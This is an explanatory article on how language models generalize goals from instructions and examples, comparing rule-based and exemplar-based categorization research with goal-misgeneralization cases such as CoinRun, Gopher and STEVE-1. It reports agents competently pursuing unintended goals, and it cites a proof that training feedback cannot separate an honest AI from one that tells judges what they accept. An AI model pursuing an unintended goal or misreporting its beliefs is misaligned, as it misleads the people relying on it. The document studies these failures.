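# Rules or similarity: how language models extend goals given in instructions and examples

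## Goals given by instruction and by example

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. People direct the model mostly by writing a prompt, which is the text it receives before it answers. A prompt can convey a goal through an instruction, examples of the desired behaviour, or both.

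No prompt covers every situation a model will meet. In a new case, the model may apply an abstract rule, or it may do what was done in the most similar cases it has seen. Psychologists have long studied these two ways of generalizing, mainly in experiments on how people sort things into categories, and researchers have since run the same tests on neural networks. The two ways of generalizing can give the same result in every familiar case but different results in an unfamiliar one, where a model may begin to pursue something nobody asked for.

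### How a prompt carries a goal

A stated goal is one that a prompt gives in words. In a commercial product, the company that deploys the model usually writes a system prompt, which comes before the conversation, and the user's messages then add particular requests. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, collected 407 system prompts from 62 vendors and sorted their text by function with a simple automatic classifier. About 58% of the classified words dealt with tools and protocols, and about 5% with safety policy. These percentages are rough, because most of the prompts are leaks or reconstructions and the classifier got only 35 of 48 blocks right in a pilot check. They still suggest that stated goals are mostly mundane, such as which tool to call, how to edit a file, or what format to answer in.

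A demonstration is a worked example or past action in the prompt that shows the behaviour wanted. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, describe a prompt that pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then ends with "goodbye". The pairs show that the task is translation without an instruction to translate. Real prompts rely on demonstrations less than the research literature might suggest. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, point out that prompts typically describe a task rather than demonstrate it, increasingly so as tasks get longer, because demonstrating a long task takes a lot of resources.

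A chat model's own earlier answers can act as examples of how to answer, even if nobody writes any, because the model normally receives the conversation so far each time it replies. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a case in which a user asked Qwen3 how to call a nested function in Python and received a tutorial of about 500 words. When the user then asked the model to reflect on its response, it produced a second full tutorial on nested functions.

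That is a single anecdote, but *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. In it, a new document contradicted an earlier statement. When both were in one message, Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the document in 94% and 98% of cases. On the same items, the rates fell to 85% and 84% when the earlier statement appeared as the model's own reply. The conflict was over facts, not goals, so the result shows only that models give extra weight to text in the assistant's role. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, apply the same idea to goals by inserting prewritten assistant turns that show a pattern contrary to the user's instruction.

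In-context learning is a change in a model's behaviour caused by what is in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. In-weights learning is a change in behaviour that training stores in those weights. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) compared the two directly in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*. Many researchers use "in-context learning" only for learning from examples. Lampinen and colleagues use it more widely. In their definition, a sequence calls for some in-context learning wherever the best possible predictor with access to everything earlier in the sequence does better than the best possible predictor with only the current input and its position. This wider sense covers instructions and role descriptions as well as examples, so it is the one needed to compare instructions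 with examples.

The two kinds of learning mix in a working model. A demonstration may teach something new, or it may only prompt the model to perform a task it learned in training. According to *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), Min and colleagues found in 2022 that scrambling the labels in a set of demonstrations often made little difference to the results. The models apparently took the topic and format from the examples and the task itself from training.

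### Why examples never fix a goal

Suppose an office assistant built on a language model sorts incoming messages, and its prompt includes a dozen messages that a person has already sorted. The person put the urgent messages at the top of the pile and left the rest for later, whether they came from colleagues or customers. All the urgent messages happened to come from colleagues.

Then a customer sends an urgent message. "Urgent messages first" and "urgent messages from colleagues first" fit all twelve examples equally well, but the two goals differ on whether the new message should go first. A hundred more examples of the same kind would not help to decide between them, but a single example showing what the person did with an urgent message from a customer would.

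Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths write in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2022) that generalization to unseen cases is "always underdetermined by data". What a system does with a new case depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies it brings to the data. In their example, a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax" and a purple circle called a "fep", and must then name a green circle. The learner should call it a dax if it generalizes by colour, or a fep if it generalizes by shape.

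Ordinary language has the same gap. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the fragment "Albert Einstein was", which could go on with "physicist", "German" or "wise". Earlier lines that call Tesla an inventor, Newton a mathematician and Curie a chemist make "German" much less likely. But they don't settle the task, because "name this person's scientific occupation" and "name what this person is known for" both fit them. Both tasks give "physicist" for Einstein, but for Margaret Thatcher, who worked as a chemist before she entered politics, the first gives "chemist" and the second gives "politician".

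So it matters which examples a prompt contains, as well as how many. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested this with two completion tasks, one pairing countries with sports and the other pairing companies with people such as their founders. For each task, the experimenters filled prompts with two, four or eight examples from one of two pools. Several rules could explain the examples in the first pool, while those in the second pointed much more strongly to a single rule. Accuracy was higher with the second pool in both tasks, and the gap generally widened with more examples. Good examples can rule out any rival goal that their author has thought of, but a rival that nobody thought of may remain, as with the sender of the urgent messages.

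### What a written instruction leaves open

Writing the goal down as "Handle urgent messages first" removes the doubt about customers but leaves "urgent" undefined. The word may appear in a newsletter's subject line and be missing from a calm note about water under the server-room door. The writer can add clauses for such cases, but each clause adds more words to interpret.

Nguyen and colleagues describe this with two properties. The specificity of a description is how little uncertainty it leaves about the task. "Write this report as an accountant" leaves most of the task open, while a step-by-step workflow leaves little open. In their message-sorting test, which has 60 possible rules, a broad note leaves 20 possible and a specific note leaves 2. Reliability is the probability that the description is about the right task, since an instruction may be out of date or meant for another job.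 On this view, an instruction is evidence about what someone wants, like an example, and though it is often far stronger evidence, it still has to be interpreted.

Understanding an instruction can require guesses about the writer. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested whether models could turn a speaker's building instructions into the coordinates of a structure. One speaker wrote literally, and the other wrote pragmatically, relying on the reader to infer what the words left out. In one version of the experiment, the model could ask a clarifying question before answering.

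Examples can also change what an instruction means. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* pairs an explicit rule with a single sentence that demonstrates a usage, and finds that behaviour depends on how the two relate. In the office, if a model sees a dozen examples in which every urgent message comes from a colleague, it could take "urgent" in the instruction to mean "urgent for the team". It would then be using the examples to interpret the instruction, which is not obviously the same as ignoring it.

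### Two ways of deciding a new case

Rule-based generalization decides a new case by the few features specified in an abstract rule, regardless of what else the case resembles. Exemplar-based generalization decides it by its overall similarity to remembered or visible examples. Under the rule "urgent first", the customer's message goes to the top because it is urgent, and its sender doesn't matter. Under similarity, the sender also counts. The message is urgent like the ones that went to the top, but it has the same sender as some of the ones that waited. If both features weigh the same, the message is equally likely to go to the top or to wait. If it also resembles the earlier customer messages in tone and subject, it probably waits.

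Dasgupta and colleagues treat the difference between rules and similarity as a matter of degree, set by how many features a learner uses, and neither extreme is always best. A learner that relies on similarity does badly on combinations of features missing from its examples, while one that relies on a rule may apply it even to real exceptions. Chan and colleagues add that similarity is useful when there are too few examples to support an abstract rule, as is usual in a prompt.

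A model that follows a rule may be following the wrong one. "Urgent messages from colleagues first" is a rule with one extra feature, the sender. An assistant that applied it strictly would leave the customer waiting, and an assistant guided by similarity might do the same. We therefore can't tell from a bad outcome alone how the model reached it.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

If the office wanted every urgent message handled first, an assistant that accurately sorts by "urgent messages from colleagues first" shows goal misgeneralization. This happens when a system competently pursues, in a new situation, a goal that fitted the examples but was not the one intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When researchers moved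 the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bengio and colleagues distinguish this from goal misspecification, in which the goal that a developer or user gives poorly represents the one they have in mind.

The same thing can happen inside a prompt. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues in which a computer evaluates an expression such as x + y − 3 by first asking the user for the unknown values. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also handled expressions with one unknown or three, but when given 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" It did so even though the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all variables were known. The behaviour fits a goal like "ask at least once, then answer". This result cannot show whether the model had abstracted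 that as a rule or was staying close to the sample dialogues, which all opened with a question.

Goal misgeneralization differs from inability. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent in a simulated 3D world that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that took a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and accumulated penalties. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, the agent got stuck. Only the first failure is goal misgeneralization, because only in that case did the agent keep its skills. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) makes a similar distinction for small language models by asking them to depart in a well-defined way from the usual objective of a familiar task. A model that still gives the standard correct answer clearly has the knowledge for the task but has failed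 to follow the request.

Here, saying that a model has adopted a goal means that its behaviour follows a consistent pattern. Shah and colleagues call behaviour consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well; the model need not desire anything or represent the goal internally. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, so an observer can tell them apart only in a situation where they would lead to different actions.

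A model can also state its goal correctly and still fail to follow it. In *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), Gemini Flash-Lite could state its constraints after every turn of conversations that put it under pressure, yet the share of runs that broke them rose from 42% after the first turn to 87% after the fifth. For GPT-5.4, that share never exceeded 21%. *ICLWorld* (2026), a test of agents that must follow a user's rule while operating computers and robots, found that GPT-6 Astra answered at least 97% of multiple-choice questions about the rule correctly before acting. But agents identified the rule and did not carry it out in 53 to 69% of cases. Some of these failures, especially with robots, may be due to clumsiness. They count as goal misgeneralization only where the agent competently did something else.

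Several kinds of evidence help show whether models generalize by rule or by similarity. Experiments on people supply the test designs and show that the two can be distinguished. Researchers can isolate causes in small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) because they control all of the training data. Pretrained language models are closer to what people use, but nobody can fully trace what they learned before the experiment. Tests with simulated agents show whether an agent keeps to a stated goal over many actions, and measurements of a model's internal activity can sometimes separate two mechanisms that produce the same behaviour.

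## Rules and remembered examples in human judgement

In a typical categorization experiment, people see simple objects one at a time, guess which category each belongs to, and find out whether they were right. After enough practice, they sort new objects without feedback. Researchers use these choices as evidence of how people generalize.

According to exemplar theories, people classify an object by its similarity to the practice objects they remember, called exemplars, while according to rule theories they apply a short test they have worked out, such as "tall ones belong to the first category". Both kinds of theory have exact mathematical versions, and much of the debate is about which version fits people's answers better and how much adjustment it needs to do so.

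### Similarity as a calculation

In Medin and Schaffer's context model (1978), people store the practice objects and compare a new object with each of them, feature by feature. A matching feature counts as 1, and a differing feature counts as a number between 0 and 1. The similarity of two objects is the product of these numbers, so one number close to 0 can make them dissimilar however many other features they share. Nosofsky explains in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality* that similarity under this rule is high only for objects that are alike on every dimension.

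Nosofsky extended the idea in the 1980s to features that vary continuously, such as size or angle. His generalized context model treats each object as a point in a space with one dimension for each feature. The distance between a new object i and a stored object j is

dᵢⱼ = ( Σₘ wₘ · |xᵢₘ − xⱼₘ|ʳ )^(1/r)

Here xᵢₘ and xⱼₘ are the values of objects i and j on dimension m. The attention weight wₘ is the share of a person's attention that goes to dimension m, and the weights add up to 1. The sign Σₘ means a sum over all dimensions. The number r determines how the weighted differences combine. With r = 1 they add, like distance along the streets of a city grid, which suits features that people can easily attend to separately. With r = 2 the formula gives straight-line distance, which suits features that people perceive as a single whole.

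Similarity then falls with distance:

sᵢⱼ = exp( −c · dᵢⱼ^p )

Similarity is 1 at zero distance, and the sensitivity c determines how fast it drops as distance grows. When c is high, only near-identical objects count as similar. Lowering c gives more distant objects some influence. The exponent p determines the shape of the curve. Psychologists usually set p = 1 for objects that are easy to tell apart, which makes each equal step in distance reduce the similarity by the same proportion.

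Finally, the model turns similarities into a choice. Write S(i, A) for the sum of the similarities between the new object and all the stored members of category A. The probability that a person puts the object in A is

P(A | i) = S(i, A)^γ / [ S(i, A)^γ + S(i, B)^γ + … ]

with one term in the brackets for every available category. The number γ (gamma) determines how decisive people are. At γ = 1 they choose in proportion to the sums, so a category with twice the summed similarity of its only rival wins two thirds of the time. As γ grows, they come closer to always choosing the category with the larger sum.

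Medin and Schaffer's product is a special case. When r and p are both 1, the similarity is the exponential of a sum, which equals a product with one factor for each dimension.

The arguments that follow depend mostly on the attention weights. Giving a dimension more weight stretches the space along it, so differences there matter more and differences elsewhere matter less. Nosofsky's working hypothesis is that people learn to attend to whatever best separates the categories. If all the weight goes to one dimension, two objects that match on it have zero distance between them, whatever their other features. In the office example from the previous section, an assistant that attended only to urgency would put the customer's urgent message on top, as if it were following a rule, even though it was only comparing messages.

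### A rule and its exceptions

Nosofsky also helped build a leading rival to his own model. Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley (1994), in *Rule-Plus-Exception Model of Classification Learning*, proposed that people form simple logical rules and remember occasional exceptions. Their model, RULEX, is easiest to follow on the nine practice objects that Medin and Schaffer used. Each object has four features, each with two possible values, written here as 1 and 2.

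| Category | Practice objects |
|---|---|
| A | 1112, 1212, 1211, 1121, 2111 |
| B | 1122, 2112, 2221, 2222 |

No single feature sorts all nine objects correctly. The rule "A if the first feature is 1" works for seven but fails on 2111 and 1122. A RULEX learner keeps the rule and stores just enough about the two exceptions to recognise them, which may be less than the whole object. Another learner may use the third feature, which also sorts seven correctly but has two different exceptions. Because the search for a rule is partly random, the model predicts that people who practised on the same objects will end up with different rules.

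To test this, the experimenters had 227 people practise on the nine objects for 144 trials and then sort all sixteen possible combinations, including seven they had never seen. There are 128 possible sets of answers for those seven. About 14% of people gave exactly the answers that follow from the first feature, and about 13% gave those that follow from the third.

An average over many people is weak evidence of how any one of them decides. The two rules put the object 1221 in different categories, and 56% of the answers put it in category A. This split could come from people who all weigh similarity in the same way and hesitate, or equally from a mixture of people who are each quite sure of one rule or the other.

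The standard exemplar model, which gives everyone the same attention weights, failed badly to reproduce the individual patterns. Exemplar theorists replied that the comparison was unfair, because RULEX allowed people to differ and their model had not. They divided the population into five groups with different attention weights, and the revised model accounted for 88% of the variation in the patterns. But it placed 93% of the people in groups that gave about 95% of their attention to a single feature, which makes them hard to distinguish from people who apply a rule about that feature.

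### People who already know the rule

People in those experiments had to find the categories for themselves. Allen and Brooks (1991) told participants the rule at the start, so their study more closely matches a prompt that contains both an instruction and examples. The objects were drawings of imaginary animals that were either "builders" or "diggers". Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, describe a version in which an animal is a builder if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. People practised the rule on one set of animals and then sorted new ones.

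Some of the new animals closely resembled a practised animal of the same category. Others resembled one of the opposite category, although the rule still gave a definite answer. People knew the rule and could see every feature it named, but they made more errors on the second group because the resemblance influenced them.

Hahn and colleagues reported in 2010 that people cannot help attending to similarity of this kind, even when it leads them into error. *Exemplar effects in the context of a categorization rule* (2023) describes a widely accepted view that this effect occurs only when each object comes across as a coherent individual rather than a collection of separate properties. This is because an object that resembles another as a whole is more likely to bring it to mind.

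Instructions strongly affect how people categorise objects. In 1989, Nosofsky, Clark and Shin told some people to sort objects by particular rules and let others learn the same categories in their own way. Formal rule models fitted the instructed group well and the exemplar model fitted it very poorly, while the reverse was true for the other group. Similarity to old objects still had some effect on the people who were applying a rule.

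### The coin and the pizza

Rips (1989) looked for a case in which people would judge an object more similar to one category but more likely to belong to another. He asked people to imagine a round object three inches across, halfway in size between the largest quarter (the US 25-cent coin) and the smallest pizza they had in mind. One group judged whether it was more similar to a quarter or to a pizza, and favoured the quarter. Another group judged which it was more likely to be, and favoured the pizza.

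People might well judge the three-inch object more similar to a quarter and still categorize it as a pizza. *Dissociation between categorization and similarity judgments* (2023) points out that only the smallest pizzas, five inches across, are within two inches of the object, so on the whole it is closer in size to quarters. But quarters all have the same size while pizzas vary, so the object could be a small pizza but not a quarter. Rips concluded that categorization could not rest on similarity alone, because people had put the object in the category they found less similar to it.

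Smith and Sloman (1994) tried to repeat the result and found that it depended on people reasoning aloud. When people only gave an answer, their categorization followed their similarity judgements. According to *Dissociation between categorization and similarity judgments*, the instructions also encouraged the use of a rule by stating that one category had a feature sufficient for membership. In the experiment closest to Rips's procedure, people chose the more variable category (the pizza, in the example) in 67% of categorization judgements and 50% of similarity judgements.

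The difference was statistically significant but weaker than Rips's result. An even split means people no longer found the object more similar to the quarter. Reasoning aloud may also explain why people used the rule at all. They can state "quarters are all the same size" as a reason, but an impression of overall likeness is hard to defend to a listener. Rips's experiment may therefore show how people decide when they have to justify their choice, more than how they decide when they don't.

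Exemplar theorists have two further replies. One is that sensitivity, c in the model, can differ between categories. If people demand a near-exact match for quarters and a loose one for pizzas, the object's summed similarity to pizzas can be greater than its summed similarity to quarters. A learner trying to be right as often as possible would do well to set the two sensitivities this way. Some independent evidence supports such adjustments. Lamberts (1994) had people study drawings of faces from two families, then told them that each new face was either a brother or a cousin of a face they had studied. Participants required a closer resemblance for brothers than for cousins.

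This reply rescues the exemplar model by giving it knowledge about a category as a whole. A person who requires anything called a quarter to match the known quarters almost exactly is close to having a rule about the size of quarters.

The other reply is that the similarity people report differs from the similarity in the formula. In an experiment by Rips and Collins (1993), people saw a chart of 100 daily high temperatures from February and August, with one peak for cold days and another for warm ones. They rated temperatures in the middle as the most similar to the whole set, although few days had those temperatures, and rated temperatures at the two peaks as the most likely to belong to it. The likelihood ratings fit the exemplar model, but no setting of the model gives the middle temperatures the highest summed similarity. So people's judgements of likeness are weak evidence about whether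 they used similarity to sort things.

### Extrapolating past an exception

Erickson and Kruschke (1998) designed a task in which a rule could put a new object in one category while its similarity to an exception could put it in another. Each object was a rectangle with one of ten heights and a short vertical line inside it at one of ten positions. Most of the practice objects belonged to one of two categories, and a cut-off on one of these dimensions separated the two exactly. Two objects were exceptions, each with its own category.

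After practice, people saw new objects of two kinds, equally far from the cut-off, but only one kind was close to an exception. If people decided by similarity to everything they had seen, they should have given the exception's label more often to the objects near it. They gave that label to 11% of the objects near the exception and 10% of those further from it. They extended the rule to new objects and treated the exception as a single case.

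To explain this, Erickson and Kruschke built a hybrid model called ATRIUM. It has a rule module, which learns cut-offs on single dimensions, and an exemplar module, which links remembered objects to categories. A gate learns which module to rely on in each part of the space. After training, it favours the exemplar module for objects very close to an exception and the rule module nearly everywhere else. ATRIUM accounted for 97.7% of the variation in people's answers, while the generalized context model, which uses only exemplars, accounted for 89.9%. ATRIUM had eight adjustable parameters and the exemplar model had three, so ATRIUM should fit somewhat better, but the gap was large.

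The nearly equal rates of 10% and 11% do not prove the point by themselves, since an exemplar model that ignores the second dimension would also produce them. Exemplar theorists objected mainly to the displays. To make a difficult task easier, Erickson and Kruschke had printed each rectangle's exact values on both dimensions next to it. People could have remembered these numbers as part of the object, and this would have changed which objects seemed alike.

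The objectors then repeated the experiment without the numbers. They trained 156 students for 406 trials each and kept the 96 who had learned the categories reasonably well. These students gave the exception's label to 34% of the new objects near the exception but only 4% of those further away, as an exemplar model predicts. ATRIUM and the exemplar model now fitted almost equally well, at 98.5% and 97.3%.

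Two explanations fit the changed result. The numbers may have altered similarity, as the objectors thought. They may also have made a rule easier to find and apply, because "category 1 if the first number is above five" is much easier to keep in mind than a cut-off judged by eye. Both studies also excluded many participants who had not learned well enough (125 of 187 in the original), so the results describe people who mastered a hard task. Still, the experiments show that a small change in how the objects appear can decide whether people extend a rule or follow the most similar case.

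### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum instead asked why people's answers sometimes look like rule use and sometimes like similarity judgements. In his number game, eight participants learned that a computer program accepts certain whole numbers up to 100. They saw one or more of these numbers, chosen at random, and rated how likely the program was to accept each of 30 others.

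When people saw only the number 16, their ratings were vague. They thought 8 somewhat more likely than 9 or 6, and 17 more likely than 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, their ratings were high for powers of two and close to zero for everything else. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, their ratings were high for numbers in that range and fell gradually outside it, dropping below one half about two or three beyond the smallest or largest example. Although the last two sets each had four examples, the ratings followed a rule after the first and similarity to the examples after the second.

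Tenenbaum's explanation uses Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with hypotheses, each with a prior probability, and revises the probabilities given the evidence. A hypothesis here is a set of numbers that the program might accept. The model has 5,083 hypotheses, some based on mathematical properties, such as odd numbers, squares or multiples of ten, and the rest on ranges, such as all the numbers from 16 to 23. In the fitted model, each kind receives half of the prior probability, and ranges of medium length receive more than very short or very long ones.

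The evidence then counts according to the size of each hypothesis. If h is a hypothesis that contains |h| numbers, and X is a set of n examples, then

p(X | h) = 1 / |h|ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 if it does not

Tenenbaum calls this the size principle. If the program accepted all even numbers, four random examples would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. There are 50 even numbers up to 100 but only six powers of two, from 2 to 64, so a single example such as 16 favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by a factor of about 8. Four examples favour it by a factor of about 4,800. The advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

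To judge a new number y, the learner doesn't pick the best hypothesis but averages over all of them:

p(y ∈ C | X) = Σₕ p(y ∈ C | h) · p(h | X)

The left side is the probability that the new number y belongs to the concept C, given the examples X. On the right, p(y ∈ C | h) is 1 if the hypothesis h contains y and 0 if it does not, and p(h | X) is the probability of h given the examples, which is proportional to its prior probability times p(X | h). The left side is therefore the sum of p(h | X) over all the hypotheses that contain y.

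After 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the average is close to 1 or close to 0, and the learner appears to follow a rule. With 16, 23, 19 and 20, many ranges of similar size fit the examples. The range from 16 to 23 contains eight numbers and the range from 15 to 24 contains ten, so the size principle favours the shorter one by a factor of only about 2.4, and the probability stays spread over many overlapping ranges. Most of these ranges include a number just outside the examples, but few include one further away, so the average falls gradually with distance.

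Tenenbaum compared the full model with two simplified versions. One dropped the size principle and counted every hypothesis that fitted the examples, which amounts to a conventional measure of similarity. The other kept the size principle but used only the smallest hypothesis that fitted, which amounts to a conventional way of choosing a rule. The full model accounted for 91% of the variation in people's ratings, the similarity version for 74% and the rule version for 47%. The similarity version did well after one example, and the rule version did well after four examples that suggested an obvious rule.

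A second experiment used made-up words and photographs of real objects. People who saw one object called a "blicket" generalized the word loosely, but after seeing three Dalmatians, or three dogs of different kinds, they settled on the narrowest category that fitted. The full model accounted for 98% of the variation in this experiment. When the hypotheses overlap densely, as with rectangles in a space of continuous features, settling on one rule takes much longer, around 50 examples.

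So whether a learner generalizes by rule depends on the number of examples, which hypotheses the learner has, and whether the best one is much smaller than its competitors. The size principle also assumes that the examples are a random sample of what the concept covers. In the office, every urgent message so far happened to come from a colleague. A learner who assumed random sampling would lean towards the narrower goal of "urgent messages from colleagues", and would lean further with every such example. The examples would still logically fit both goals, but the learner would treat the absence of customer messages as evidence for the narrower one.

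### Whether there are two modes at all

Tenenbaum sees rules and similarity as two ends of a continuum rather than fundamentally different computations. But he allows that the brain may have a separate process for each, used as a shortcut to approximate the full calculation in the circumstances where that process works best.

Hahn and Chater start from a more basic worry, that rules and similarity are each broad enough to include the other. A procedure for computing similarity is a kind of rule, and any rule can be treated as a measure of similarity by counting two things as maximally similar when the rule gives them the same answer and completely dissimilar otherwise. Allen and Brooks's rule about builders is a realistic example. A person could get the same answers by counting features and checking whether there are at least two, or by comparing each animal with an ideal builder and accepting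 a close enough match.

They define the difference by how a person matches a new case to stored knowledge. A rule such as "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" requires a strict match, since its condition either holds or doesn't. It is also more abstract than the case, because it leaves out the animal's size and colour. A comparison with a remembered dog allows a partial match, and the remembered dog is as detailed as the new animal. Strict matching without abstraction would recognize only cases identical to old ones, so it could not generalize. Some theories combine partial matching with abstraction, proposing that people store a list of typical features and accept whatever has enough of them. On this definition, the two ways of recognizing a builder differ even though they give the same answers.

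Hahn and Chater hold that a system follows a rule, or decides by similarity, only if it contains and uses a representation of the rule or of the old cases. A planet's orbit conforms to Newton's laws, but the planet does not follow them in this sense because it contains no representation of them. By this standard, the ordinary trained networks of the 1990s neither followed rules nor decided by similarity, because they stored no rules or past examples. Language models are a less clear case, because the examples in the prompt remain available to them while they answer.

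Few experiments can therefore show by themselves whether people use rules or similarity. People who learn to press a button for longer when they see a larger shape will press for longer than ever before if the shape is larger than any in practice. Copying the response to the nearest remembered shape can't produce that, so Hahn and Chater count it as strong evidence against similarity. But it doesn't prove that people use a rule, because a very simple network with one input and one output would do the same. Other experiments give weaker evidence. For example, people who have memorized letter strings from a hidden grammar can recognize its patterns in strings made of entirely different letters, a little better than chance. They could have learned rules or remembered the old strings in an abstract form. Hahn and Chater conclude that several kinds of evidence may be persuasive together even if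 none is decisive alone.

Pothos (2005) gives up the sharp division between rules and similarity. In his account, a rule is a similarity judgement that involves only one or a few of an object's properties, and what people normally call similarity involves most of them. Dasgupta and colleagues measure the difference in learning systems in a similar way, by the number of features a learner uses. This makes the question easier to test, since one can vary a feature that isn't part of the rule and see whether the answers change. But it leaves out part of what Hahn and Chater's definition captures. A count of features can't separate "at least two of three features" from "close enough to the ideal builder", because both use the same features.

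Some psychologists argue the opposite, that people have two separate systems. Ashby and colleagues (1998) proposed that one system learns rules that people can put into words while the other learns boundaries that they cannot. They tested five people on overlapping categories for which the best boundary used two features, one more informative than the other. All five sorted as if their boundary were tilted towards a simple rule about the more informative feature. Ashby and colleagues took this as a sign of the verbal system and argued that the exemplar model predicted no such tilt. Exemplar theorists showed that the model does predict it if people learn to attend more to the more informative feature, as the model already assumed. In their simulations, the best boundary had a slope of 0.60, equal attention gave a slope of 0.56, and giving a third of the attention to the less informative feature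 lowered it to 0.27.

Knowlton and Squire (1993) found that amnesic patients sorted dot patterns into a newly learned category about as well as other people, but were much worse at recognizing patterns they had seen before. They inferred that categorization does not depend on memory for individual cases. Nosofsky and Zaki (1998) reproduced both results with a model that uses the same memory of individual examples for both tasks. To simulate the patients, they lowered the model's sensitivity, which is its ability to tell similar patterns apart. Lower sensitivity makes it much harder to tell an old pattern from a new one, but not much harder to judge whether a pattern is roughly of the right kind. With a harder category, the patients should do worse than other people if Nosofsky and Zaki are right, but about as well if categorization has a separate memory system.

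These replies show that a single system could explain much of the evidence for two, but not that people have only one. Exemplar theorists concede that they made several of the adjustments after seeing the data, and that a model with enough adjustments could fit almost anything. Their best defence is that the model can fail to fit the data, as it did for people who were following an explicit rule. That failure also shows the limit of their claim, which covers only people who learn categories from examples and are free to choose their own strategy.

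Researchers agree more widely that behaviour varies with the circumstances, but not on how it varies. *Comparing Exemplar- and Rule-Based Theories of Categorization* finds that people use rules when objects are easy to confuse and exemplars when they are distinct, and suggests that learners begin with rules. Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018) found no consistent shift from rules to exemplars with more learning, and in several of their conditions individual participants used both. *Individual differences in learning and transfer* (2014) reports that, in complex tasks, some people concentrate on the examples and others on extracting an abstraction, and that this tendency may be a fairly stable trait.

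Hahn and Chater think it is more useful to ask how rules and remembered examples work together. A general statement can be added directly to a system of rules, but the rules are hard to revise in response to a single new case. A store of examples can easily take in a new case but cannot hold a general statement. People learn both from being told and from experience, so neither system alone would be enough for them. Hahn and Chater compare this to the law, where judges use both statutes and precedents, with the Anglo-American tradition giving more weight to past cases and the continental tradition more to rules.

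## What each way of generalizing predicts for goal misgeneralization

A system that extends a goal by rule should fail in different situations from one that extends it by similarity. The first demonstrations of goal misgeneralization were not designed to tell the two apart, and most of them fit either account. An example with three past messages and one new one shows where the accounts' predictions differ.

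### Early cases

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained the coin-collecting agent described earlier using reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts by trial and error and training makes rewarded actions more likely. The agent played CoinRun, a video game whose levels run from left to right past enemies and obstacles. It was rewarded only for getting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level.

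After the experimenters moved the coin, the agent still ran to the wall at the end of the level. It could have learned to move right or to move to the wall. To test which, the experimenters made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times that it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different wrong goal from the part that chooses actions, despite the same training.

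Langosco and colleagues defined goal misgeneralization only for reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues' 2022 definition covers any learning system. It also requires that the system be capable of pursuing the intended goal, meaning that a little tuning, such as a better prompt or a short round of extra training, would be enough to make it pursue that goal well in the new setting.

Gopher's needless questions fit this definition. When given 9 − 8, Gopher asked "What's 8?", then answered correctly once the user replied "8", so it could do the arithmetic. The prompt's instruction described a computer that evaluates expressions "involving zero or more unknown variables", which includes expressions like 9 − 8, but the examples all had two unknowns.

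Lifshitz, Paster and colleagues (2023) describe a similar mistake in *STEVE-1*, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. The agent takes its goal from a line of text or from a video clip of less than a second. Shown a clip of someone punching a cow, it might run to the nearest animal and punch that instead. They call such overgeneralizing one of the agent's most common mistakes, but do not say how often it happened. They add that it helps when the exact task is impossible, for instance because no cow is nearby, but hurts performance when the task is achievable.

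The same agent could also copy irrelevant details, even though it could ignore a relevant one (the cow). The clip for building a tower showed a tower made of logs, and after enough training the agent sometimes collected logs before building, although dirt would have worked.

Better feedback during training would not remove this ambiguity. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for honesty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose developers reward an AI system for correct answers and never misjudge one. The system may learn to report what it believes or to give whatever answer the judges would accept. Both behaviours earn full reward in training, so no method that relies only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system.

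### One message in numbers

Suppose the office assistant's prompt contains three sorted messages: a routine one from a customer and a routine one from a colleague, both left for later, and an urgent one from a colleague, put first. The new message is an urgent one from a customer. The examples include both levels of urgency and both kinds of sender but not this combination, as in the partial exposure test that researchers use on learning systems.

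The rule "urgent messages first" puts the new message first, but the rule "urgent messages from colleagues first" does not. The context model from the previous section gives a probability instead. Suppose the sensitivity is 3 and urgency and sender each get half of the attention. Messages that differ in one feature then have a similarity of e^(−1.5), or about 0.223, and messages that differ in both have a similarity of e^(−3), or about 0.050.

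| Example | What happened to it | How the new message differs | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent, from a colleague | First | Sender | 0.223 |
| Routine, from a customer | Later | Urgency | 0.223 |
| Routine, from a colleague | Later | Both | 0.050 |

The probability that the new message goes first is the similarity to the one message that went first, divided by the sum of all three similarities:

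P(first) = 0.223 / (0.223 + 0.223 + 0.050) ≈ 0.45

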